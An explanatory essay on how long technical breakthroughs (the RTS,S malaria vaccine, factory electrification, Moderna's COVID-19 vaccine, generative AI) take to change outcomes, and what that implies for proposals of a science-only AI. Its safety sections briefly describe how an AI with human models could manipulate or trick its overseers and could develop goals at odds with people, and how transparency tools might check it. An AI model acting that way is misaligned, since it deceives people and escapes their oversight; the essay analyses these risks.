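# The adoption gap: from technical breakthroughs to changed outcomes, and what it means for science-only AI

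## What is the adoption gap, and what does it have to do with science-only AI?

The adoption gap is the time and effort it takes to get from a working technical solution to the change in the world that people wanted from it. A new drug helps patients only after doctors prescribe it, and a new reactor design supplies power only after someone funds and builds the reactor. Economists and public health researchers have long studied these delays, and AI safety researchers now discuss them too. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm. Some researchers in the field have proposed building a powerful AI that works only on science, engineering and mathematics and has no knowledge of how people think. Such a system might be much safer than the alternatives, but it might also produce excellent designs that nobody uses, because much of the work that follows a design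 requires working with people.

### The first malaria vaccine

Scientists at the drug company GSK created the first malaria vaccine, RTS,S, in 1987. The health nonprofit PATH joined GSK in developing it in 2001, and the later dates here come from PATH's *Developing the world’s first malaria vaccine (RTS,S)*. In 2004 researchers found that the vaccine protected children under five. A much larger trial, from 2009 to 2014, enrolled 15,459 infants and young children at 11 research centres in seven African countries. Among children who received all four doses, malaria episodes fell by about 40% over four years and severe cases by about 30%.

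Children outside the trials still had to wait for the vaccine. In January 2016 the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended pilot programmes in three to five areas, and these began in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi in 2019. The WHO recommended the vaccine for wide use in October 2021. In 2022 it prequalified the vaccine, attesting that it was safe, effective and of good quality. This allowed UNICEF, the UN children's agency, to buy doses and Gavi, an alliance that helps poorer countries pay for vaccines, to fund their introduction. Cameroon started the first routine programme on 22 January 2024, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM).

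The length of the gap depends on the starting date. Counting from 1987 gives 37 years, but that is too long because nobody knew then whether RTS,S worked, and its developers later changed the adjuvant, the ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Counting from the 2004 result gives 20 years, and counting from the end of the large trial gives about ten. The last figure fits the definition best because nobody had strong evidence of a working solution before then. Ten years is still a long time when the disease kills more than 600,000 people a year. PATH reports that deaths from all causes fell by 13% among children eligible for the vaccine in the pilot areas.

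The malaria vaccine took so long partly because the parasite is complex and adaptable. But the experts in Gavi's *It Took 35 years to Get a Malaria Vaccine. Why?* also blamed a lack of urgency and funding. Most of the people at risk live in poor countries, so large companies had no strong business case for investing. *Why we didn't get a malaria vaccine sooner* (2023), by Saloni Dattani, Rachel Glennerster and Siddhartha Haria in *Works in Progress*, proposes using advance market commitments in future, in which funders promise to buy a product before it exists. This remedy would change how people make agreements and involves no new science.

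In the 1960s Mao's government set Chinese scientists to search ancient texts for malaria remedies, and a 4th-century reference to wormwood led them to the drug artemisinin. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, says the discovery took almost a decade to leave China, and that another twenty years of "wrangling between international agencies and pharmaceutical companies" passed before combination treatments with artemisinin became widely available in the countries that needed them. Testing took up a large share of the vaccine's history, but on this account the drug's longer delay came from the difficulty of getting organisations to agree.

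### Downstream work

Downstream work is everything between a finished design and its effect: testing, approval, finance, manufacture, persuasion, coordination and use. Nearly every stage has a technical part and a part that depends on people. The examples in the last column come from PATH.

| Stage | Technical part | Part that turns on people | RTS,S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Trial design, measurement, statistics | Finding sites, gaining families' consent | 11 centres ran the large trial |
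| Approval | Evidence of safety and quality | Answering the doubts of regulators and advisers | The WHO asked for pilots before recommending wide use |
| Finance | Cost reduction | Bargaining with funders | Gavi, the Global Fund and Unitaid paid for the pilots |
| Manufacture | Process engineering, quality control | Licences and contracts | GSK agreed to transfer production to Bharat Biotech of India by 2029 |
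| Persuasion | Clear data for others to use | Convincing ministries, health workers and parents | PATH staff worked with health ministries on communications |
| Coordination | Scheduling and logistics | Getting separate bodies to move in step | UNICEF purchases depended on WHO prequalification |
| Use | Simple dosing, easy storage | Families coming back for every dose | A full course takes four doses |

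The tasks in the two middle columns affect each other. A cheaper vaccine makes it easier to bargain with funders, and a well-designed trial leaves a regulator with fewer doubts. But the two kinds of task require different abilities. Someone with a perfect understanding of immunology and statistics but no understanding of people could plan the trial, but could not persuade a health ministry to host it.

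Arrival in a country is also different from wide use there. Economists call the spread of a technology among its possible users over time its diffusion. They distinguish the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country, from the intensity of use, how much people use it once it has arrived. Malaria vaccination has recently reached new countries quickly. Global Health EDCTP3, a European partnership that funds medical research, counted 24 African countries with routine programmes by November 2025, 21 of which had started in the previous two years. Wide use is taking longer. In July 2023 only 18 million doses of the RTS,S vaccine were available for the period to 2025, and Gavi reports that 12 countries had to share them. As late as November 2026, eNCA's *Jab by jab, house by house, Nigeria slowly rolls out malaria vaccine* (2026) described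 Nigeria's rollout as still at an early stage. Malaria killed an estimated 579,000 people in Africa in 2024, according to allAfrica's *Five Years On, Africa Sees Results from Malaria Vaccine* (2026).

### Human models and science-only AI

A human model is an AI's knowledge of how people think, what they want, what they approve of, or what someone could lead them to believe. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant discuss the risks of such knowledge in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). One of their examples is a system that predicts very accurately whether people would approve of an outcome from its description. Such a system has learned what looks good to people with limited information and time to think, which may differ from what they would want after careful reflection.

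An AI can acquire human models without anyone intending it. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this to be much more likely for a system that learns from human text and video than for one that learns in a virtual environment. Today's leading AI systems learn from huge amounts of human writing, so they have human models even when proving theorems. A human-facing AI is one that both models people and works with them, for example by writing, advising, negotiating or persuading.

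The main reason to avoid human models is the risk of manipulation. A system that can predict how people will react is similar in design to one that can exploit those reactions, and a programming mistake could turn the first into the second. Kumar and Garrabrant add that people can check a system's work more independently when the system has little information about them.

Science-only AI is a proposal to train and use an AI only on science, engineering and mathematics, without models of human beings. Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, called it "STEM AI" in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). As he describes it, developers would train a model purely on abstract technical problems and use transparency tools, which inspect what goes on inside a neural network, to make sure that the model was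 not thinking about anything else. Without detailed knowledge of human behaviour, the model would be much less able to trick the people in charge of it.

Hubinger thought that a sufficiently capable STEM AI could still develop goals that put it at odds with people. It might also create other models that reasoned about the world outside its permitted subjects. He hoped that both problems would be easier to prevent in an AI that did not model humans.

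Besides safety, Hubinger asked of each proposal whether a leading team could train the system without losing its lead, and whether the finished system could do what people wanted advanced AI for. He called the second criterion performance competitiveness. It matters because a perfectly safe proposal can be worthless. Doing nothing is safe, he points out, but it doesn't reduce the danger from everyone else's AI. For STEM AI, he describes performance competitiveness as "perhaps one of the biggest sticking points", since confining the system to technical problems could severely limit its usefulness.

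He also gave a reply. Some purely technical problems are so valuable that solving them might be enough. Hubinger names protein folding and nanotechnology, and thinks that the economic gains from such work "could easily surpass those from any other form of advanced AI". It might lead to cures for major illnesses. If those benefits are the reason for building advanced AI in the first place, a STEM AI would be an acceptable substitute. The gains might even give its owners a decisive strategic advantage, a lead over everyone else large enough to let them invest heavily in making other kinds of AI safe. (He worried, too, that new technology from a STEM AI could make dangerous AI easier to build.)

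This reply moves quickly from the solved problem to the benefit. Knowing how a protein folds does not by itself cure an illness. Someone still has to find a molecule that acts on the protein, test it in patients, win approval, manufacture it and get it to the people who are ill. Hubinger may be right about the size of the eventual gains, but he doesn't say how soon they would come or who would have to do the remaining work.

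### From a solved problem to a better future

Kumar and Garrabrant had raised this difficulty as a question a year earlier. Suppose researchers have solved a complex task that has nothing to do with people, such as theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing (building objects atom by atom to an exact design). How does anyone use that to produce a better future? They were arguing for more research on AI without human models, and they listed this question among the difficulties of their own position without claiming to have an answer.

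They were mostly concerned with instructions and values. Somebody has to translate a useful aim into a precise task that makes no reference to people, which is hard to do without leaving out something important. Giving everyone, or a few people, access to an extremely capable system also does not obviously lead to a future in which their values are realised. The adoption gap adds a more ordinary problem. People may know exactly what they want, and have a correct design for it, and still fail to get anyone else to use it.

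One practical application of theorem proving is formal verification, which uses a machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. A perfect theorem prover would presumably make these proofs easy to produce, but people would still have to decide what the program should do, write that down precisely, and convince the companies and public bodies that depend on older software to replace it. Atomically precise manufacturing is harder to judge. It might bypass many of the suppliers and factories that slow down ordinary products, but the machine's owners would still need permission to run it, or a way to act without permission.

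A long adoption gap does harm, but most technologies still work when they are finally adopted. The RTS,S malaria vaccine prevents as much malaria per child in 2026 as it would have in 2016. Advanced AI may be different because of what people in the field call the acute risk period, the time during which someone could build an AI that causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and nothing reliably prevents it. A solution that arrives after the catastrophe is useless. Some researchers therefore look for a pivotal act, a single action large enough to end this period, which would usually require advanced AI. MIRI (2017) expected that automating a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks could be enough, which is one reason a science-only AI seemed worth considering.

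### The argument in four premises

Put together, these points make an argument against relying on science-only AI:

1. Outcomes change only after people have done the downstream work.
2. Much of that work consists of persuading and coordinating people.
3. An AI without human models cannot help with that part.
4. People working without such help may be too slow for the acute risk period.

Therefore science-only AI is strategically weak: even a safe and brilliant one might not end the acute risk period in time.

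The conclusion could be true even if such an AI were safe and did a great deal of good over several decades. It also depends on an unstated comparison with human-facing AI. If human-facing AI could not speed up persuasion and coordination either, the adoption gap would hold back every kind of AI equally and would be no reason to prefer one to another. Because "much" and "may" are matters of degree, the strength of the argument also depends on how many years are actually involved.

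Premise 1 is a historical claim. The evidence for it comes from technologies for which we know both when the first working version appeared and when it had a measurable effect on output, health or safety. The first date has to be chosen carefully because, as RTS,S shows, setting it too early can make years of unfinished research look like slow adoption. A technology that changed outcomes almost immediately, with very little work after the design, would be evidence against the premise.

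Evaluating premise 2 requires knowing what caused the delay, as well as how long it lasted. The causes can be hard to determine even with good records. The pilots in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi were meant to establish whether the vaccine was feasible, safe and effective in ordinary clinics. One could count them as testing, which is technical, or as time spent convincing a cautious institution. Cheap, proven fixes that people still don't use provide cleaner evidence, because the technical work is finished and any remaining delay must have another cause.

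Taken literally, premise 3 is close to true by definition, because a system that knows nothing about people cannot negotiate with them. But one could dispute whether such a system could make negotiation unnecessary. A product might be so much better or cheaper that buyers need no persuading. A demonstration might change a government's mind without an advocate, or a handful of actors might be able to deploy a solution on behalf of everyone. Past cases of each kind are relevant to the premise. How much technical work a science-only AI could do also matters, since many technical tasks involve people. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a mass transit system, an engineering problem that is very difficult to specify without some model of the passengers.

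Premise 4 compares the length of the acute risk period with the time people need for downstream work when they are in a hurry. Nobody can observe the first, so estimates have to come from forecasts about AI, but there is a historical record of the second. Experience seems to shorten downstream work. The WHO recommended a second malaria vaccine, R21, in October 2023 and prequalified it that December, whereas the first, RTS,S, was not prequalified until the year after its recommendation. PATH attributes R21's rapid progress partly to the data and lessons from RTS,S. An action to end the acute risk period would have no predecessor to learn from, so first attempts are the closer comparison.

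## How long have past inventions taken to change economies?

Economists have studied delays like the malaria vaccine's since the 1950s, mostly for whole technologies such as electricity and the telephone. Their estimates range from two years to more than a century. Much of this variation comes from which event they count as the start, and whether they stop counting when a technology arrives or when it has changed how much people produce.

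### Measuring the spread of a technology

The oldest method counts adopters. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches plotted the share of corn land in several American states that farmers had planted with hybrid seed, and the curves looked like a stretched letter S. A few people take up a technology early, most of the others follow within a fairly short time, and the last holdouts come in slowly. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, give the standard formula, which in simplified notation is:

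Y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

Y(t) is the share of possible users who have adopted by year t. L is the share who eventually adopt, b sets the speed of adoption, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Adoption is fastest when the share reaches L/2, at t = −a/b. Going from 10% to 90% of L takes about 4.4/b years, which is 22 years if b = 0.2 and 11 years if b = 0.4.

Adoption follows an S-curve partly because firms differ in size, skills and money, so some gain from a technology sooner than others. Firms also watch each other, and each success lowers the risk for those that waited. A cheaper or better product will speed up adoption among firms that could not yet profit from it, but firms waiting for evidence need somebody to convince them.

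An S-curve treats a company with one telephone the same as a company with a thousand. Later researchers therefore estimate the adoption lag and the intensity of use separately. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, show how with telephone lines. If one plots the logarithm of each country's lines, relative to the size of its economy, the curves have nearly the same shape but sit in different places. A curve further to the right means that telephones arrived later, and a lower curve means that people used them less. The basic equation is:

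y = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

Here y is the logarithm of use in year t, τ is the year of invention, D is the adoption lag and β₁ reflects the intensity of use. The logarithm climbs steeply just after the technology arrives and then flattens, so the bend in the curve indicates when it arrived, even if nobody recorded the first user. The method often fails, and Fink and colleagues kept only 57% of their 2,233 country-technology pairs. They dropped imprecise estimates and those that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention.

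### Adoption lags over two centuries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink and colleagues studied 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. They report that the lag fell from about 50 years in the period before 1950 to 15 years in the period after 2000.

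The figure of 15 is hard to match with their estimates for single technologies. Only two of the 31 date from after 2000, the 3G and 4G mobile networks, and their average lags are seven years and two. Averaging everything invented since 1950 gives about 17 years. The starting events also differ, as some of their estimates show:

| Technology | Starting event | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Silicon cell at Bell Labs, 1954 | 56 years |
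| Electric cars | General Motors prototype, 1973 | 37 years |
| Wind power | Large, reliable turbine in Denmark, 1978 | 23 years |
| 2G networks | Launch in Finland, 1991 | 8 years |
| 3G networks | Public launch in Japan, 2001 | 7 years |
| 4G networks | Commercial launch in Norway, 2009 | 2 years |

The lag for solar power starts too early, like the 1987 date for the malaria vaccine, because it counts from a laboratory device that was far too expensive for ordinary electricity supply. The lag for mobile networks starts when customers could already make calls, which leaves out a lot of downstream work. Lags have probably become shorter, since they were already falling by about 0.9% for each later year of invention among technologies from before 1990. But the two-year lag for 4G does not measure the time from a working design to widespread use.

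Lags depend more on the technology than on the country. Fink and colleagues find that differences between technologies, considered alone, account for 58% of the variation, and differences between countries for 28%.

### Arrival and output

A technology can reach a country and barely change its economy if few people use it. If a machine raises output by half wherever it is used, but only 2% of production uses it, total output rises by 1%. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the technologies they have adopted at 53% of the intensity of advanced economies, and cars at about 24%. Mobile networks appear to be an exception, with 4G at 135%, but the 4G data include everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

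Comin and Mestieri found that over two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon they adopted new technologies but fell behind in how much they used them. When they put both trends into a model of economic growth, the income gap between Western and other countries grew by a factor of 2.9 between 1820 and 2000, compared with 3.9 in reality. Late adoption explained much of the divergence in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, the main cause was that poorer countries had the technologies but used them less, which Comin and Mestieri do not try to explain.

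A worldwide average can also be the wrong comparison, because an action to end the acute risk period might need only a few rich countries, and those have usually adopted technologies decades before everyone else. But even in those countries, getting a technology early did not guarantee that results would follow soon after.

### Why electric motors took forty years to pay off

Light bulbs were on sale by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet in 1900 an observer would have found little sign that electricity was making businesses more efficient, according to History News Network's account of work by Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that output in American manufacturing, relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades,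 then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

Before electricity, one large steam engine drove a whole factory through shafts and belts, which all turned at the same speed. Owners stacked the work on several floors to keep every machine close to the engine. Factories first added electric motors to this system. In group drive, each motor turned a section of shafting that ran a group of machines. The building, the belts and the route materials took through the factory changed little, so the gains were modest. Owners kept their steam-age plants because scrapping one that still worked would have cost more than it saved.

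After about 1914, power from large central stations became much cheaper, partly because engineering improved and partly because utilities had escaped regulation by individual towns and could raise money for regional networks. The investment boom of the 1920s then gave firms a reason to build new factories, where they could use unit drive, with a separate motor on each machine. Without heavy shafts overhead, factories could be light, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved faster, and a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Electric drive also saved energy, but Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considered the extra output from the same capital and labour more important.

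David and Wright attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to the combination of new, electrified factories and a changed labour market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers hired more carefully and kept workers longer.

This history is good evidence that inventions change outcomes only after further work, but weaker evidence that this work is mainly persuasion. Factory owners had sound financial reasons to keep their old plants, and no advocate could have changed those reasons. A science-only AI might have designed a better factory layout decades earlier, since that was an engineering problem. People would still have had to change the regulation of utilities, raise the capital and reorganise jobs.

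### The productivity J-curve

Rebuilding a business around a new technology takes effort that official statistics mostly miss. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) models how this omission distorts measured productivity. For example, if 100 workers make 100 units a month and their employer moves ten of them to redesigning production, output falls to 90. The statistics record a 10% drop in productivity because they do not count the new design as output. Once the design is ready, the 100 workers make 120 units, and measured productivity jumps. Part of that jump is the return on the earlier, uncounted investment. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, and a graph of the error dips and then rises like a J.

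When the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software is counted, the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 is 15.9% higher than the official figure. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) found that the corresponding effects for AI were still small but growing.

A J-curve could explain why a valuable technology has no visible effect on productivity for years. But a technology of little value would also have no visible effect, so flat productivity figures don't show which kind it is.

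### How fast generative AI has spread

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, has gained users very quickly. A study for a technology industry association found that 75% of American adults had tried it in November 2026, up from 45% two years earlier, and that 30% used it every day (Wham, 2026). Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which draws on repeated national surveys, estimates that 60.8% of people aged 18 to 64 were using it in August 2026. It also estimates that generative AI took a third as long as personal computers to reach about 44% of workers. Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude, says adoption was fast partly because people could use generative AI without special training, on equipment they already had.

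AI has spread unevenly between countries. In February 2026, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems. More than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

In August 2026, 40.5% of employed Americans in the Harvard survey used generative AI for work, but it took up only 5.3% of all work hours and saved 2.1% of them. Users saved roughly 24 minutes for every hour of use, so the total saving is small mainly because people use it for so little of the week. In late 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming, who run the survey, estimated that it took up 1 to 5% of hours and saved 1.4%. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports slightly higher figures from the survey for May 2026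 than for August, at 45.2% of workers and 6.3% of hours. The lower August reading may be noise, but it hardly suggests explosive growth.

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) call adoption "widespread but shallow". Some workers in most occupations use generative AI, but in most of those occupations fewer than half do. In a survey of 38,375 American adults, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found that 8% of workers accounted for half of all the hours saved by AI.

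Saving time does not automatically raise a firm's output, because workers may spend the spare minutes on something else. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected a productivity gain of 1.4% over the next three years. But economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimate that generative AI has raised American labour productivity by 1.3% since ChatGPT appeared, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*. They calculated that figure from the time workers said they had saved, not from measured output.

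### Does diffusion set a speed limit on AI?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think AI will follow much the same path as electricity. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* they predict that its transformative effects will take decades, even if the technology keeps improving fast. They divide the process into four stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, getting individuals to adopt them, and adapting organisations and laws. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* they argue that improving an AI's design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are obvious.

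Slow adoption can also hold back invention. Narayanan argued in a World Bank presentation that AI now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it first. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on the Second Thoughts site, illustrates this with AlphaZero and self-driving cars. AlphaZero surpassed every human at chess after about three hours of playing against itself, while self-driving cars have been in development for some twenty years because engineers have to test them on real roads. A science-only AI could learn to prove theorems much as AlphaZero learned chess, but learning to design drugs would be more like developing a self-driving car.

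Narayanan and Kapoor dispute that AI has spread unusually fast. They call giving millions of people access to a new feature deployment, and say diffusion begins when people change how they work. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, less than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. They also object to comparisons with the personal computer, because PCs were expensive and people may have used them for more hours. When they wrote the original essay, the best estimate was that AI assisted 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. The August 2026 figure is 5.3%, so use has deepened, but it is still a small part of the working week.

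One reply is that AI may be able to do the work of adoption itself. A capable AI might learn how an office works and fit itself in, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes this view to the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, among others. The idea is plausible, and the slow uptake of present systems does not refute it, since the idea is about much more capable systems. It would not help a science-only AI much, though, because fitting into an office requires models of people. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the gap slows human-facing AI as well.

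Competition might also speed up adoption. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that start-ups or lightly regulated countries adopt AI early and drive more cautious rivals out of business. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that safety rules, liability and customers' caution would slow the early adopters too, at least where mistakes are dangerous.

The economic data of 2026 so far support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *AI as Normal Technology* that the journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepts their view of the labour market. He points out that American economic growth has been average, unemployment is below 5%, and employment and wages have risen even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. These figures cannot settle what happens next. An economist looking at electricity in 1900 would also have seen a normal economy, and AI is gaining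 users faster than electricity did. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens similarly argues that a gradual start does not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

Kapoor and Narayanan also limit their claim, writing that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption to cause harm. This limit matters for the acute risk period. They expect society to cope by strengthening its defences, but hospitals, companies and governments would have to adopt those defences at the usual speed.

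## How much of the time to impact is design?

A science-only AI would mainly speed up design, and how much that helps depends on how long everything else takes. If design takes a tenth of a project's time, an AI that designs instantly would shorten the project by only a tenth. But it is often hard to say where design begins, and a better design may also be quicker to test.

### The bottleneck formula

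In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up a program only as far as its work can run in parallel. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies his law to people working with AI. If design takes a share p of a project's total time, and AI makes design s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here 1 − p is the time that stays the same, and p/s is the reduced design time. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p).

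Taking a new drug from research to approval in the United States often takes 12 to 15 years, according to Axios' *OpenAI lobbies for expanded AI role in life sciences* (2026). A blog post, *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*, puts the work before human trials at roughly a third of the time. If we take p = 1/3 as an example, doubling the speed of that work makes the whole project 1.2 times as fast. Making it ten times faster gives 1.43, and making it instant gives 1.5, which would shorten a 12-year project to eight years.

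The formula assumes that the stages happen one after another and that a change in design does not affect the other stages. The first assumption fails if funders pay for several stages to run at once, and the second fails if better designs are easier to test.

### The Moderna COVID-19 vaccine

The American company Moderna and government scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine in two days. It uses messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making a protein, in this case the spike on the surface of the virus. The dates up to the first injection come from Moderna, as does the planned start of the large trial, from a later announcement (2020). *FDA issues EUA for Moderna COVID vaccine* (Mezher, 2020) gives the date of authorisation, and *FDA Authorizes Second US COVID-19 Vaccine* (POZ, 2020) gives the date of full approval.

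| Date | Event | Days since the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2020 | Chinese authorities share the virus's genetic sequence | 0 |
| 13 January 2020 | Scientists finalise the vaccine's sequence | 2 |
| 7 February 2020 | Moderna completes the first batch for trials | 27 |
| 16 March 2020 | First volunteer receives a dose | 65 |
| 27 July 2020 | Planned start of a 30,000-person trial | 198 |
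| November 2020 | Trial results show that the vaccine works | About 310 |
| 18 December 2020 | US regulator authorises emergency use | 342 |
| 31 January 2022 | US regulator grants full approval | 751 |

Design took two of the 342 days before authorisation, or about 0.6%. If design had taken no time, the project would have been 1.006 times as fast. The 277 days from the first injection to authorisation made up 81% of the total.

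The whole process was still very quick. *Target Product Profile Analysis of COVID-19 Vaccines in Phase III Clinical Trials* (2021) gives the normal time as more than ten years. The adoption gap was even shorter, because nobody had strong evidence that the vaccine worked until November. Authorisation came about a month later, and US officials expected to ship 5.9 million doses the following week, according to CIDRAP's *FDA authorizes Moderna COVID vaccine for emergency use*. The gap for the malaria vaccine was about ten years.

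### Counting the earlier research

Two days were enough to design the vaccine because other researchers had already solved the hard problems. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani, Nagar and colleagues, 2023) traces the vaccine to four inventions.

One was mRNA that the body would tolerate. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman worked for more than a decade to make mRNA that did not set off severe inflammation, and succeeded in 2005. The Nobel Assembly (2023) credited their discoveries with contributing to the record speed of vaccine development. Another was the fatty particle that protects mRNA and carries it into cells, which grew out of research from the 1960s.

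The third concerned the shape of the spike, which changes when the virus fuses with a cell. In 2013, research on a different virus showed that a vaccine works better if it presents the shape from before fusion, and in 2016 scientists worked out that shape for a human coronavirus. *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines* says that similar work on MERS, a related disease, prepared the way for Moderna's design. Finally, researchers had to learn how to turn mRNA into a vaccine for people. They tested one in mice in 1993 and began the first human trial, of a rabies vaccine, in 2013. Moderna had already taken nine other infectious disease vaccines into trials.

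Counting from the mouse experiment adds 27 years, which raises the share of time before January 2020 to about 97% and the formula's ceiling on the speed-up from 1.006 to about 30. Counting from 2005 gives a share of 94% and a ceiling of 17.

None of these figures is a good estimate of the time an AI could have saved. The two days leave out nearly all the science. The 27 years include some persuasion and a lot of waiting for mice, cells and volunteers, which faster thinking would not have removed. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example of a scientist whose field failed to support a promising idea for years. A science-only AI might have found the right chemistry much earlier, but someone would still have had to convince funders that it was worth testing.

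Early research looks small when measured by spending. Lalani and colleagues found that the US government spent $337 million on this research before the pandemic, about 1% of the $31.9 billion it had spent on these vaccines by March 2022. These figures exclude private and foreign money, and $5.9 billion in government grants only indirectly connected to the vaccines.

### What money and parallel work removed

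Companies usually wait for the results of one stage before they pay for the next, because most candidates fail. If a trial takes nine months and building a production line takes six, doing one after the other takes 15 months, while doing both at once takes nine. But if the company does both at once and the trial fails, it is left with a useless production line.

In 2020 governments agreed to pay much of that cost. When the first volunteer received a dose, Moderna was already making material for the second trial. Before that second trial began, Moderna's *Phase 2 study expected to enroll 600 participants* described US government support for late-stage trials and larger-scale manufacturing. Of the money the US government spent on mRNA vaccines during the pandemic, 92% went on advance purchases and 7% on clinical trials. The government promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses before anyone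 had fully shown that they were safe and effective.

Money could not shorten the four weeks between a volunteer's two doses. The large trial also had to continue until enough participants had caught the disease to compare the vaccinated group with the others, which happened fairly quickly because the virus was spreading fast.

So people can finish downstream work very quickly without help from AI when they agree there is an emergency. This weakens the argument that people would be too slow for the acute risk period. However, COVID-19 was already killing people in every country that paid for vaccines, and an AI catastrophe might give much less visible warning.

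### Supply, refusal and the 100 Days Mission

Authorising COVID-19 vaccines did not make them available to everyone. By the end of 2021, most people in rich countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries. Advance purchases contributed to this gap because governments that paid early got doses first. The United States later bought a billion doses from Pfizer and BioNTech to donate abroad, at a much lower price than it paid for its own population's doses.

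Where doses were plentiful, the remaining obstacle was refusal. Many Americans never took a free vaccine for which *mRNA vaccines against viral pathogens* reports about 94% efficacy. A faster design process would not have changed their minds. Even so, COVID-19 vaccines of all kinds prevented 20 million deaths in their first year, according to an estimate cited by Lalani and colleagues.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which paid for Moderna's first trial batch, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale production within 100 days of recognising a new pandemic threat. The G7 governments backed this goal, called the 100 Days Mission, in 2021. In 2020, Moderna's first volunteer got a dose on day 65, and testing and review took another 277 days. At the same pace to a first dose, the 100-day target would leave 35 days for testing and review, and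 the gap between two doses would use up 28 of them. Most of the saving therefore has to come from work before the outbreak, such as testing prototype vaccines against related viruses and keeping trial sites and factories ready.

### How much faster could research become?

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to a whole research project. They collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Most were either below threefold or very large (above tenfold for physical tasks and above fiftyfold for cognitive ones). They concluded that current AI could roughly double the speed of both kinds of task, and that future AI might make physical tasks 25 times faster and cognitive tasks 100 times faster.

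The large speedups come from particular tasks under favourable conditions. In one task, an AI took eight minutes to write an encyclopedia-style article that human editors said would take them 10 to 40 hours. The speedup was smaller for a robotic chemistry system, which made a set of 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120.

Hebenstreit and colleagues then take the time that AI can shorten, divide it by the speed-up, and add the time set by biology. Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of cognitive work, nine months of laboratory work that can be sped up, and three months of waiting for biological processes such as cell growth.

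| Scenario | Cognitive work | Laboratory work | Fixed waiting | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | 9 | 3 | 36 |
| Both kinds of work 2 times faster | 12 | 4.5 | 3 | 19.5 |
| Only cognitive work 100 times faster | 0.2 | 9 | 3 | 12.2 |
| Cognitive 100 times, laboratory 25 times | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.6 |

An AI that thought 100 times faster but had no robots would make this project only about three times as fast. With robots, the project would be ten times as fast, and the three months of waiting would take up 83% of the total time instead of 8%.

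Eight senior biomedical researchers compared these estimates with projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. All seven who answered thought the figure for designing experiments was too high, and seven of eight said the same about running experiments and about generating hypotheses. They found large gains in paperwork more plausible. Four of seven accepted the figure for ethics approval, and four of eight accepted the one for writing papers.

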